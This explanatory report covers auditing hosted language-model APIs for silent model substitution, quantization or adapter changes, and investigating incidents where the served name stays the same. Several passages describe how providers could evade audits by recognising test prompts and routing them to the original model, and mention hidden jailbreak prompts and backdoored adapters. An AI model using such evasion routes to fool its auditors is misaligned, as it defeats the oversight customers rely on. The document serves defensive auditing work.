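Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one paid request per prompt. Most of the work happens on the auditor's own machine, which runs the trusted copy. In their trials, the steps were:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and generate 100 replies to each prompt with the trusted copy.
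2. Score every reply by how unexpected its tokens are to the trusted copy. At each position, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply, so a reply made entirely of first choices scores 0.
3. For each prompt, find where the service's reply falls among the 100 trusted scores. If it scores higher than 83 of them, its percentile is 0.83. A random number breaks ties.
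4. Test whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its reply comes from the same distribution as the others and is equally likely to take any rank among them. If the service runs a different copy that produces improbable tokens more often, too many of its replies will fall at high percentiles.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

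ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest percentile, and the sum covers all n percentiles. With 100 prompts, an even spread would put the smallest percentile near 0.005 and the next near 0.015. The statistic adds up the squared distances between the observed percentiles and these evenly spread positions. The auditor concludes that the models differ if chance would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time.

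Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that sends only some requests to the cheaper copy. They measured power with 0% to 100% of requests going to that copy and reported the average power over all shares (the area under the curve). The table compares their rank test with the MMD test when both use the same number of paid requests.

| Copy | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
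| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

A test that can't detect any difference would still score about 0.05 because of false alarms, so the rank test failed to distinguish the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma from their originals. This failure is less of a safety concern because 8-bit copies refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did in the audits described earlier, but a customer who paid for 16-bit weights might still object. The result also depends on the prompts, and average power for the 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.392 to 0.136 on programming tasks.

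The rank test can also detect adapters. Zhu and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on 500 examples, either harmless ones from Alpaca or harmful ones from BeaverTails. The test detected the change within the first of five passes through the data and had more power than the MMD test in every configuration. It also had the most power when they compared five open models in pairs, replacing one model with the other.

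Some of the test's highest scores came from services whose weights hadn't changed. Its average power was between 0.858 and 0.895 when Zhu and colleagues added a hidden jailbreak prompt to Mistral-7B or Gemma-2-9B. The test also reacts to changes in temperature and in top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. Because it tests the whole deployment, including the prompt and sampling settings, a positive result doesn't show that anyone changed the weights.

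Zhu and colleagues then tested commercial providers. The rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% when they ran the same model on a different type of GPU in their own laboratory. Both services clearly behaved differently from the reference, but the result doesn't show whether the cause was rounding, the template or something else.

With Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged every trial, while the rank test flagged only 19%. The researchers found that the service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged 21% of trials.

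### How many requests does an audit need?

Zhang and colleagues developed a test called IRIS that estimates this number in advance. The auditor asks the service for short random strings, such as 16 random zeros and ones. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each deviates from randomness in its own way, such as by starting too often with the same digits. Before the test, the auditor collects strings from a trusted service and likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on features such as how often each symbol appears. A reply that is sufficiently untypical of the advertised model counts as a "tell".

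The number of requests needed is

m* = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where δ is the chance of missing a substitution that the auditor is willing to accept, ε is the share of requests that go to the cheaper copy, and q is the probability that a reply from the cheaper copy is a tell. The formula follows from a short calculation. Each request produces a tell from the cheaper copy with probability εq, so the chance of seeing none in m requests is (1 − εq)^m, which is at most e^(−εqm). Setting e^(−εqm) equal to δ and solving for m gives m*.

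In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues substituted a 4-bit copy for the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B and measured q = 0.42. If 10% of requests go to the copy and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it, the auditor needs m* = 3.00 / (0.1 × 0.42) = 71.3 requests, which rounds up to the 72 that Zhang and colleagues report.

The result depends heavily on the prompt. With a prompt asking for one number between 1 and 100, q was only 0.06, too close to the rate for honest replies to be useful. Larger models were easier to test. With features that ignore the reply's length and format, q rose from 0.35 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.00 at 4 billion, which cut the number of requests needed to about 30. The comparison included no larger models.

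The formula is seriously limited because it covers only missed substitutions. It assumes that the auditor raises the alarm at the first tell, but honest replies can be tells too. In the Qwen example, the threshold allowed about 5% of honest replies to be tells. At that rate, an auditor who checked 72 replies from an honest provider would find at least one tell, and wrongly accuse the provider, 97.5% of the time.

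One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 72 requests, the threshold must count fewer than 0.07% of honest replies as tells, and confirming that rate takes thousands of trusted replies. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 3,000 trusted replies are enough to audit at most 50 requests, and 10,000 are enough for at most 166. A stricter threshold may also lower q.

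The other remedy is to count the tells and check whether there are more than an honest provider would produce. The table compares this with the first-tell formula for q = 0.42 and a 5% chance of a miss. The counting figures use a normal approximation, assume that 5% of an honest provider's replies are tells, and allow a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Share of requests sent to the copy | Requests by the first-tell formula | Requests when counting tells |
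|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | about 10 |
| 50% | 15 | about 33 |
| 30% | 24 | about 75 |
| 10% | 72 | about 490 |
| 5% | 143 | about 1,750 |
| 1% | 714 | about 39,000 |

If a provider halves the share of traffic it sends to a cheaper copy, a user needs twice as many requests to detect the copy under the formula. If the user is counting telltale signs in the outputs, the number nearly quadruples when the share is small. A provider that sent 1% of its traffic to a cheaper copy would be very hard to catch, but it would also save very little.

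Real audits may need a larger sample than calculated. Zhang and colleagues planned audits for 258 pairs of models, aiming to detect a 30% share with 90% power. Average power was 73%, and only 17.8% of the pairs reached the target. They attribute the shortfall to calibration on only about 33 replies per pair. Each pair also consisted of two different models, which should usually be easier to tell apart than two precisions of the same model.

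### What a difference between providers means

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of providers that offer the same open model through OpenRouter, and could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs. DeepInfra's 4-bit version of a DeepSeek model was easy to tell from Novita's 8-bit version, with an AUC of 0.97. But two providers that both listed Mistral Nemo as FP8 were even easier to tell apart, with an AUC of 1.00. The only pair they couldn't distinguish served Llama-3.3-70B in two different 16-bit formats.

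So a customer who compares two providers should expect a difference, and the listed precision may not explain it. *CertClaim* (2026) similarly criticises equality tests, which compare the service with the claimed model in one reference configuration. An honest provider that changes its deployment therefore looks the same as one that substitutes a model.

Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers, and customers had no easy way to check. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released a public benchmark, the K2 Vendor Verifier, which focuses on tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) extended it to the reasoning model and reported that an independent evaluation by Andon Labs also found the official service much better at tool calls.

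A broader tool followed with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had often reported strange benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking. Moonshot traced a "significant portion" of these cases to wrong sampling settings. A wrong temperature can lower a score even if every weight is correct. Moonshot first responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in the thinking mode of its own service.

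On one benchmark, Moonshot found a stark difference between its own service and an outside provider's. It then tested more providers and called the difference widespread. Its announcement gives no scores for individual providers, so it's unclear how much they differ.

The new tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, checks that the provider enforces the right settings before running benchmarks that each target a particular kind of fault. A competition maths test with long answers is meant to catch damage from quantization and KV cache errors that short tests miss. Another test measures whether the model calls tools when it should and formats the calls correctly. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is too much for most customers to repeat every week.

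Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits if customers think other providers are worse. But it has published most of the tests along with reference scores, so others can check its claims. Its order of checks also makes sense for the insurer's engineer. Confirming the temperature takes minutes, and she should do it before accusing anyone of running a cheaper copy.

### Where outside tests fail

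A provider that wants to cheat can try to recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that detects known benchmark questions and sends only those to the original model. The rank test is harder to recognise because it sends ordinary prompts, each only once. However, Zhu and colleagues haven't tried the test against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

Requests for random bits are much easier to spot. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that caught all 13 obvious versions and three of four reworded ones. They then asked for a made-up device log line containing the bits, which got past a different filter that looked for bare strings of bits in the replies. But they concede that a provider whose router can identify a request's purpose could still evade the test.

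Routing can also weaken a test even when no one intends to cheat. OpenRouter, for example, tends to keep a conversation with one provider, so 80 requests in one conversation might all reach the same copy. In a simulation with a 30% share, IRIS detected the substitution every time when the gateway routed each request independently, but only 77% of the time when it routed them in blocks of about 16. The engineer should therefore spread her requests over many separate conversations, preferably over several days.

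All of these methods need a trusted reference. The rank test needs the trusted copy's ranking of every token, so it works only for models with published weights. IRIS needs only text from a trusted service, so it can also test closed models. For a closed model, that service is usually the developer's own, and if the developer changes the copy there, the reference changes too.

A customer without a reference can still compare a service with its own past. If the insurer had saved a few hundred replies to fixed prompts in September, its engineer could test the October replies against them. This would detect a change but couldn't show whether the September copy was the right one. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, so the engineer should repeat any positive result before acting on it.

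*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a cheaper check, tracking how many tokens the service reports for the same prompts. In a simulated switch from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o-mini, the count for every prompt matched the reference before the switch and differed by −7 to 23 tokens afterwards. The check works because different models split text differently, but a quantized copy normally keeps the original tokenizer, so its prompt token counts would stay the same.

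### Evidence that needs the provider's help

Token probabilities are more informative than text because even a small change in the weights alters them. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone, provided the auditor has a trusted copy. But the probabilities varied a little between GPUs and versions of the serving software, so the auditor has to decide how much variation is normal. In March 2025, 4 of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no probabilities, and any provider can stop returning them.

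Stronger proof would have to cover the computation itself. In principle, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider ran a particular model without revealing its weights, but this still takes a great deal of computation for large models. TOPLOC needs less. The provider commits to a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as it answers, and a checker can later use the fingerprint to detect a changed model, prompt or precision.

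Cai and colleagues favour attested hardware. Some processors, including recent NVIDIA GPUs, can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't alter. The hardware takes a digest of the software loaded there and signs it. A customer can check the signature and compare the digest with a published value. The customer then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the provider.

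The slowdown seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one GPU with and without the protection. With 64 requests at a time, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9%. With one request at a time, it fell by 15%. They didn't measure a model large enough to need several GPUs.

The harder part is deciding what to measure and getting providers to offer the measurement. The customer needs published digests of the weights and serving software that other people can inspect, to compare with the signed measurement. The measurement must also cover the rest of the deployment, including any adapter, the prompt template and the sampling settings. The connection has to end inside the protected area, or a provider could attest one machine and answer from another. If the server can load adapters while it runs, a measurement taken at launch won't include any loaded later.

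## How is an incident investigated when the model name has not changed?

The operator's own engineers can examine the server directly, so they don't have to rely on statistical tests of its replies. But the weights that produced a bad reply may exist only in the memory of a running process, and a restart, often the first thing people try when a server malfunctions, erases them.

### What goes wrong when responders trust the name

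Suppose the insurer learns in October that its assistant has been telling customers that their policies exclude leaks. The response team finds the same served name in the September and October logs, so it rules out the model as the cause and looks for something else that changed. It finds last week's edit to the prompt template in the version history, blames that edit, and restores the old template.

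Restoring the template can make matters worse because it may require a restart. If the files in the model folder have changed since the last restart, the team will replace the model while trying to fix the prompt. If the replies then improve, everyone will go on believing that the template was at fault.

Next, an engineer downloads the base model named in the log and sends it the customers' questions. It answers them correctly, and the team attributes the complaints to random variation. But the base model lacks the adapter and the rounding errors of the quantized copy that served the customers, so this test could only have found a fault in the base model.

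Responders can also make the opposite mistake of blaming the weights too quickly. In the two real incidents described below, the faults were in the software that ran the model, not the weights.

### Preserve the running server

The engineer should first stop sending customers to the affected server without shutting it down. She should also block runtime loading, so that no request can change the adapter, and then copy

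- the launch command, the environment variables and the version of the serving software
- the server's model list, with the `root` and `parent` of every entry
- the server log since the last start, including every line about loading an adapter
- the weights, adapters, configuration, tokenizer, template and generation settings on disk, with their modification dates and digests.

The files on disk may be newer than the weights in the running server's memory. To check, the investigator can start a second server from the copied files on the same type of hardware, send both servers the same prompts and compare their token probabilities. If the results differ by more than those of two servers freshly started from the same files, somebody has probably overwritten the files, and the old process may hold the only copy of the weights that produced the customers' answers. In that case, she should keep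 the old process running until the investigation ends, even though an idle GPU server is expensive.

If several servers share the traffic, she needs the same records from each.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) also puts this step before containment and includes copies of the model weights in it. An early-stage proposal on an online forum, *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, reserves the first six hours mainly for preserving evidence, before a preferred explanation, which at the insurer would have been the template, becomes the official account.

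A company that rents its model can't do any of this and has to ask the provider. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that the contract may not mention forensic cooperation, so companies should negotiate it before an incident.

### Find which combination answered each request

One served name can cover several deployed combinations, and an average over all of them can hide a serious fault in one. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude in 2025. Users began reporting worse replies in early August, but according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It eventually found three separate infrastructure bugs.

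The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

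Even if every misrouted request had failed, the overall failure rate in early August would have risen by less than one percentage point. Grouping all requests by server type would have made the difference obvious. To do this, an engineer needs a log that links each request to the server and files used to answer it. The table compares the fields she needs with the coalition's list of essential attributes for AI logs.

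| Field in each log entry | On the Coalition for Secure AI's list? |
|---|---|
| Time, request ID and session ID | Yes, with a trace or session ID |
| Served name | Yes, as model name and version |
| Server instance and time of its last start | No |
| Digest of the base weights | No |
| Digest of each adapter, and whether it was separate or merged | No |
| Precision, and digest of the quantized build | No |
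| Template version and the final prompt, as token IDs | Prompt text only |
| Sampling settings, including any random seed | No |
| Version and launch options of the serving software | No |
| Provider, if a router chose one | No |
| Full reply, retrieved documents and tool calls | Yes |

Most of these values stay the same between requests, so a server could store them once as a record, compute a digest of that record, and write only the digest in each log entry. It would have to compute a new digest whenever it loaded or replaced an adapter or weights, including while it was running. An identifier that an operator types by hand could, like the served name, stay the same when the model changes.

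Digests and settings also contain no customer text, so an operator can keep them longer and show them to more staff. This helps because privacy rules can slow an investigation. Anthropic's internal controls limit when its engineers can read conversations, and the company says this prevented them from examining the interactions they needed to find the bugs.

If the old log lacks these fields, the engineer can compare the time of each request with the times of the server's restarts and adapter loads. She should mark as unknown any requests that fall too close to a change to assign with confidence. She should also include the requests that nobody complained about, since a server with twice the traffic will attract more complaints even if it works as well as the others.

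### Switch to a known combination

To contain the incident, the insurer should return to a whole combination that it has tested and still has on file. Restoring only one part may create a combination that nobody has tested. If the insurer changed both its adapter and its precision in October, combining the September adapter with the October 4-bit weights would give customers a third version.

The insurer can make the switch before it has an explanation. Anthropic never reproduced the third of its bugs on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the suspect change there as a precaution. If the assistant is still misinforming customers about their cover, the insurer should switch as soon as it has preserved the server, and match the old requests to combinations afterwards.

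If complaints stop after the switch, that is weak evidence about the cause, because the switch replaced the adapter, the precision and perhaps the serving software at once, and also restarted the server.

### Reproduce the fault

The engineer now sends the logged prompts to the preserved server, with the original sampling settings and the whole earlier conversation. One attempt is rarely enough. If a fault appears in 12% of replies, she needs 24 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 1%, she needs 299.

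Reproducing the error once also proves little. If the September version made the same error in 2% of replies, there would be a 38% chance of seeing it at least once in 24 attempts. She therefore has to run both versions and compare their error rates. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, also said that AI systems' varying outputs make incidents hard to reproduce.

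Anthropic's third bug was in a compiler. It affected an approximate method that the company's servers used to find the most probable next tokens faster. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations. The results also depended on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An engineer who replayed one request at a time on a quiet server might therefore never have seen the failure.

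Anthropic had unknowingly been hiding this bug with a workaround. In December 2024, its engineers found that their servers sometimes dropped the most probable token because some steps of the calculation ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so they added the workaround. They removed it in late August 2025, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem, and the compiler bug appeared. No digest of the stored weights would have revealed the original precision problem, so the log needs the version and launch options of the serving software.

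### Isolate the cause

Once the engineer can reproduce the fault, she changes one part at a time. It makes sense to start with the prompt and the sampling settings because they are the easiest to test.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an investigation where this paid off. An engineer ran Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier on a copy of Kimi K2 served by vLLM. On the benchmark's 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. The vLLM server produced only 218 valid calls. With a gap that large, it would have been natural to suspect a damaged copy.

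The engineer instead built the complete prompt outside the server and sent it to a simpler endpoint that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights were the same in both tests, so the fault had to be in the way vLLM prepared the prompt. Further work uncovered three problems:

- vLLM didn't pass on a setting that makes the template mark the start of the assistant's turn. Without the mark, the model often continued the conversation as plain text and made no tool call.
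- vLLM converted empty messages in the history into a small data structure, and the template printed the raw code of that structure into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser expected tool-call identifiers in one exact format, and threw away otherwise valid calls that deviated from it.

After the first fixes, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the results table, or 971 according to the text. For its part of the repair, Moonshot changed the template files in the model's Hugging Face repository. Two companies could therefore run the same weights under the same name and get very different results, depending on which commit they had downloaded.

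Some of the remaining gap came from the model calling tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts the model to the listed tools, which vLLM lacked. So an official service may perform better than the published weights alone.

If the fault remains with the right prompt and settings, the engineer next checks the adapter and the precision. In an invented example, the insurer replaced its claims adapter and moved from 16-bit to 4-bit weights in the same week. The engineer sends the same 1,000 prompts to all four combinations of adapter and precision and counts the replies that break the company's rules on advising customers.

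| | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old adapter | 2% | 3% |
| New adapter | 3% | 12% |

Each change alone adds 1 percentage point. If the effects simply added up, the two together would give 2 + 1 + 1 = 4%. The actual rate is 12%, so the combination accounts for another 8 points, which statisticians call the interaction:

interaction = 12 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 8 points

Multiplying the effects doesn't explain the result either. Each change alone multiplies the rate by 1.5, which would give 4.5% for both.

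A team that tested only one change at a time could easily draw the wrong conclusion. With the new adapter on the 16-bit weights, it would see a rate of 3% and rule out the adapter. With the old adapter on the 4-bit weights, it would see 3% again and rule out quantization. If it started from the faulty version instead, restoring either the old adapter or the 16-bit weights would lower the rate from 12% to 3%, so two engineers who each restored a different one could both believe they had found the only cause.

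This pattern could arise if the new adapter left many replies close to the boundary between following and breaking a rule, and rounding then pushed some of them across. The table alone can't confirm this.

The engineer must measure the 12% on the preserved files, since a rebuilt copy could have different rounding errors. The old adapter at 4 bits may be harder to test. If the insurer merges its adapters before rounding, it may never have made that version, in which case the engineer has to build one with the same quantizer and settings. The 3% applies only to that build, so she would be safer making several.

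### How many changed replies count as evidence?

An investigator can conclude almost nothing from a single changed reply. Even 8-bit copies changed the judged result on 3% to 10% of prompts in Kaya's tests, so a few different answers are normal after any change of weights. The investigator needs to check whether more replies got worse than got better.

The engineer can find out with a paired test, in which both versions answer the same prompts. She ignores the prompts on which both versions break the rules or neither does. The others are discordant: on b of them only the new version breaks the rules, and on c only the old one does. If neither version is worse, each discordant prompt is as likely to fall in one group as in the other, like a coin toss. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for this in 1947:

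χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the versions are equally good, a value above 3.84 occurs by chance about 5% of the time. The next table continues the invented example and compares each changed version with the old adapter at 16 bits.

| Version | Only this version breaks the rules (b) | Only the old version does (c) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| New adapter, 16-bit | 22 | 12 | 2.9 |
| Old adapter, 4-bit | 25 | 15 | 2.5 |
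| New adapter, 4-bit | 115 | 15 | 76.9 |

The first two results are below 3.84, so the 1-point rises may be chance. The third is far too large for that.

With few discordant prompts, the formula becomes unreliable, and the engineer should calculate the coin-toss probability directly. One discordant prompt is no evidence, because it has to fall on one side or the other. Five prompts that all got worse would still be inconclusive, because five tosses all land the same way 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for six tosses.

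McNemar's test compares two versions, so it can't measure the interaction. If we treat the four sets of replies as independent, the 8-point interaction has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance is a poor explanation. With only 100 prompts, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and chance could plausibly explain an interaction of the same size.

The choice of prompts can also produce a false result. Suppose customers complain about 50 bad answers, and both the old and new versions get such questions wrong one time in ten. If the engineer sends those 50 prompts to the old version, about 45 answers will be fine, and the old version will look much better, even though the new version would do just as well on a second try. She can use the complaints to learn what the fault looks like, but she needs fresh prompts to measure it, and ten rewordings of one question shouldn't count as ten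 separate prompts.

### Find the other services

The same adapter or build may be running elsewhere in the company under another name, so the engineer should search for the file's digest. In the invented example, she should look first for services that combine the new adapter with 4-bit weights, because a service that runs the adapter at 16 bits may show no obvious fault.

A digest search misses versions made from the file by merging or quantizing it, because each has its own digest. To find them, the investigator needs an inventory that records which files each version was made from.

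Faults in serving software spread in the same way. Anthropic first saw its compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug. That day, it also added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Searching for every service with the same change might have avoided the eight-day delay.

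### What official guidance asks responders to record

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, recommends logging the model's name and version partly to detect unauthorized model swapping. This works only if the version changes whenever the files do. In its framework, the coalition also asks investigators to collect system configurations and "model versions and parameters". A careful engineer could read this as including adapters and precision, but someone in a hurry could record only the served name.

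The coalition released a second paper at the same time, on signing model files. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) presents signing as a way to prevent tampering before deployment. Signatures would help with an incident like the insurer's if the server checked them each time it loaded a file and logged the result. They wouldn't reveal that an adapter works badly with a 4-bit build if both were properly signed.

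In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. (The US government now calls AI "super intelligence".) It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. According to a lawyers' summary, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, responders should preserve whatever model weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments and logs the investigation needs, then rebuild from verified copies of the weights, code, container images and tool configurations.

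The summary doesn't mention adapters or precision, although the full document may be more specific. An adapter consists of weights, so the advice arguably covers it. But a responder who copied only the base model's folder could miss an adapter stored elsewhere.

The agencies' definition of an incident also leaves out much of what can go wrong with a derived copy. It covers agents that take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, so wrong advice about leaks wouldn't qualify. The agencies count the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, and so don't treat those actions as the primary cause of such an incident. Responders might therefore have to examine the adapter before they knew whether the definition applied.

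NIST's general guidance raises a similar classification problem. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* that attacks on AI systems, including tampering with models in the supply chain, be separated from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. A planted adapter would belong to the first category and an adapter made in good faith that fails after rounding to the second, even if customers saw identical replies. The team needs to preserve the same evidence in either case, so it can classify the incident later.

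Guidance on model files may become more specific. In May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) described changes to NIST's main incident-response guide as possible. By November, NIST had published its workshop report, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that the agency now planned the update. NIST may also extend its advice on log management to cover events in a model's life cycle, the origin of models and forensic evidence. Loading a new adapter and replacing a 16-bit file with a 4-bit one would be obvious events to include.

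## What should an inventory of adapters and quantized copies record?

When a customer complains about a reply, the insurer needs to know which files produced it and where else those files are in use. A list of served names doesn't show this, so the inventory needs a separate record for each deployed combination of files. A server that offers a base model with five separate adapters runs six combinations, counting the base model alone.

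### One complete record

The table shows an invented record for the insurer's October assistant, with each digest cut to its first four characters. The insurer merged a tone adapter into the base model, quantized the result to 4 bits, and loaded the claims adapter on top.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hugging Face commit 5d20, weights digest 7c41 |
| Tone adapter | Internal version 3, digest 19ae, rank 8, α = 16, scaling 2, merged |
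| Claims adapter | Internal version 7, digest e603, rank 16, α = 32, scaling 2, separate at 16 bits |
| Claims adapter trained on | Base weights 7c41, at 16 bits |
| Order of steps | Merge tone adapter (result b8f2), quantize, load claims adapter |
| Quantization | GPTQ, 4 bits, groups of 128, output layer at 16 bits, configuration digest 60d3 |
| Quantization tool | Release and build settings, container image 2f77 |
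| Calibration data | 512 anonymised customer questions, digest 4be7 |
| Quantized build | Digest a95c |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | Digests c018 and 83fb |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, top-p 0.9, limit of 600 tokens |
| Serving software | vLLM, container image d4e6, launch options digest 0b39 |
| **Combination identifier** | **3f9a** |
| Owner | Claims software team |
| Approval | Approved 2 October 2026 for home-insurance questions, test report 58 |

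The digest of the quantized build is enough to identify the file. The method, tool and calibration data show how it was made, which matters if the insurer loses the file or finds a fault in any of those three.

The record also shows that the claims adapter now runs on different weights from the ones its maker trained it on, which is a reason to test the whole combination.

### An identifier for the log

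The combination identifier is a digest that the server's software computes from all the rows above it, written as text. The text needs a fixed format because an extra space or a different order of fields would change the digest. If somebody replaces the claims adapter, its digest changes, so the identifier changes too, even if the served name and file path stay the same. As with the log fields described earlier, this works only if the software computes the digests from the files it loads.

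The owner and approval status stay outside the digest. Otherwise, approving a copy would give it a new identifier, and the test report would no longer match the log. The served name also stays outside, because two services can run the same combination under different names. It belongs in a deployment history:

| Combination | Server | Served name | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91be | claims-1 | claims-assistant | 3 September, 09:10 | 4 October, 02:15 |
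| 3f9a | claims-1 | claims-assistant | 4 October, 02:17 | Still running |
| 3f9a | broker-2 | broker-help | 5 October, 11:40 | Still running |

If a customer complains about a reply from 6 October, the engineer finds 3f9a in the log and looks up its record. The history shows that the insurance brokers' assistant runs the same combination. If the log records only the server and the time, she can still find the combination in the history.

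She can also search all records for a single file. A search for 19ae finds every build that contains the tone adapter, because each record lists what went into the build as well as the finished file.

### Details that are easy to leave out

A label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully describe how a file was made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and processor type, and only 19 named the llama.cpp release.

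They then tried to remake eight published files from the information and inputs that the publisher disclosed. Only one matched the published weights exactly. Seven matched on an x86 computer when they also supplied the precision of each weight matrix, which the "Q4_K_M" label did not specify. On another type of processor, they also had to turn off a compiler shortcut that combines a multiplication and an addition and rounds only once.

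The calibration file also needs its own digest. It holds statistics that the quantizer uses to decide which weights to round most carefully. When Liu and Tsai regenerated one from the same model and text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.006%. Quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tensors.

Such differences may have little effect on behaviour. In one test, turning off the compiler shortcut changed perplexity by only 0.06%. But an engineer who rebuilds a lost file needs all these details, because she can confirm that she has the same file only if its digest matches.

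An inventory should record each adapter's scaling rule, which is easy to miss, as well as its rank and α. Most adapters multiply BA by α/r, but some configurations use α/√r. With a rank of 16 and α = 32, the multiplier is 2 under the first rule and 8 under the second, a fourfold difference that the rank and α alone would not explain.

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) showed in *Audit Before You Merge* how much the strength of a merge can matter. They merged four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full and half strength. On a set of school maths problems, the original model solved 70.7%, the full-strength merge 60.3% and the half-strength merge 70.5%. On programming problems, the original scored 62.8%, the full-strength merge 44.5% and the half-strength merge 56.1%.

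The order in which adapters are merged sometimes matters. When a program adds adapters together, the order affects only rounding. But Aharon and colleagues also tested a method that removes from each new adapter any directions that earlier adapters already use. Under that method, merging the tone adapter before the claims adapter would give different weights than the reverse order.

### How far to trust declared ancestry

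Public model pages already include some of this information. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a field called `base_model`, in which an uploader can name one or more parent models. A second field gives the relationship as adapter, merge, quantized or finetune. Hugging Face infers the relationship unless the uploader sets it. It advises publishers to link quantized copies this way and document differences in performance.

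The field is useful but weak evidence because it is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. The remaining 70% aren't all omissions, since some of those models have no parent to declare. Even a correct entry names a repository rather than a specific version of its files. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, advises adapter publishers to document the exact base revision and chat template as well.

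A missing label in the middle of a chain can also mislead, because a model fine-tuned from a quantized copy looks like an ordinary fine-tune if the copy's page has no quantization label. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a classifier to fill in such missing labels. An engineer can use a predicted label to decide where to look, but should mark it as a prediction in the inventory.

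The adapter's configuration file is usually better evidence because the training software writes it automatically. It contains the rank, α and the base model's name or path. But the path may point to a folder on the trainer's computer, and anyone can edit the file.

An adapter's declared base is still worth checking. Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for adapters for two particular models and sampled 80 of the results. Of the 62 they could load, 41 declared a different base from the one the researchers wanted. These adapters may work well on their own bases, and the sample reflects how Hugging Face ranks search results, so the figure shows how easily a user can pick the wrong adapter, not how many adapters are faulty.

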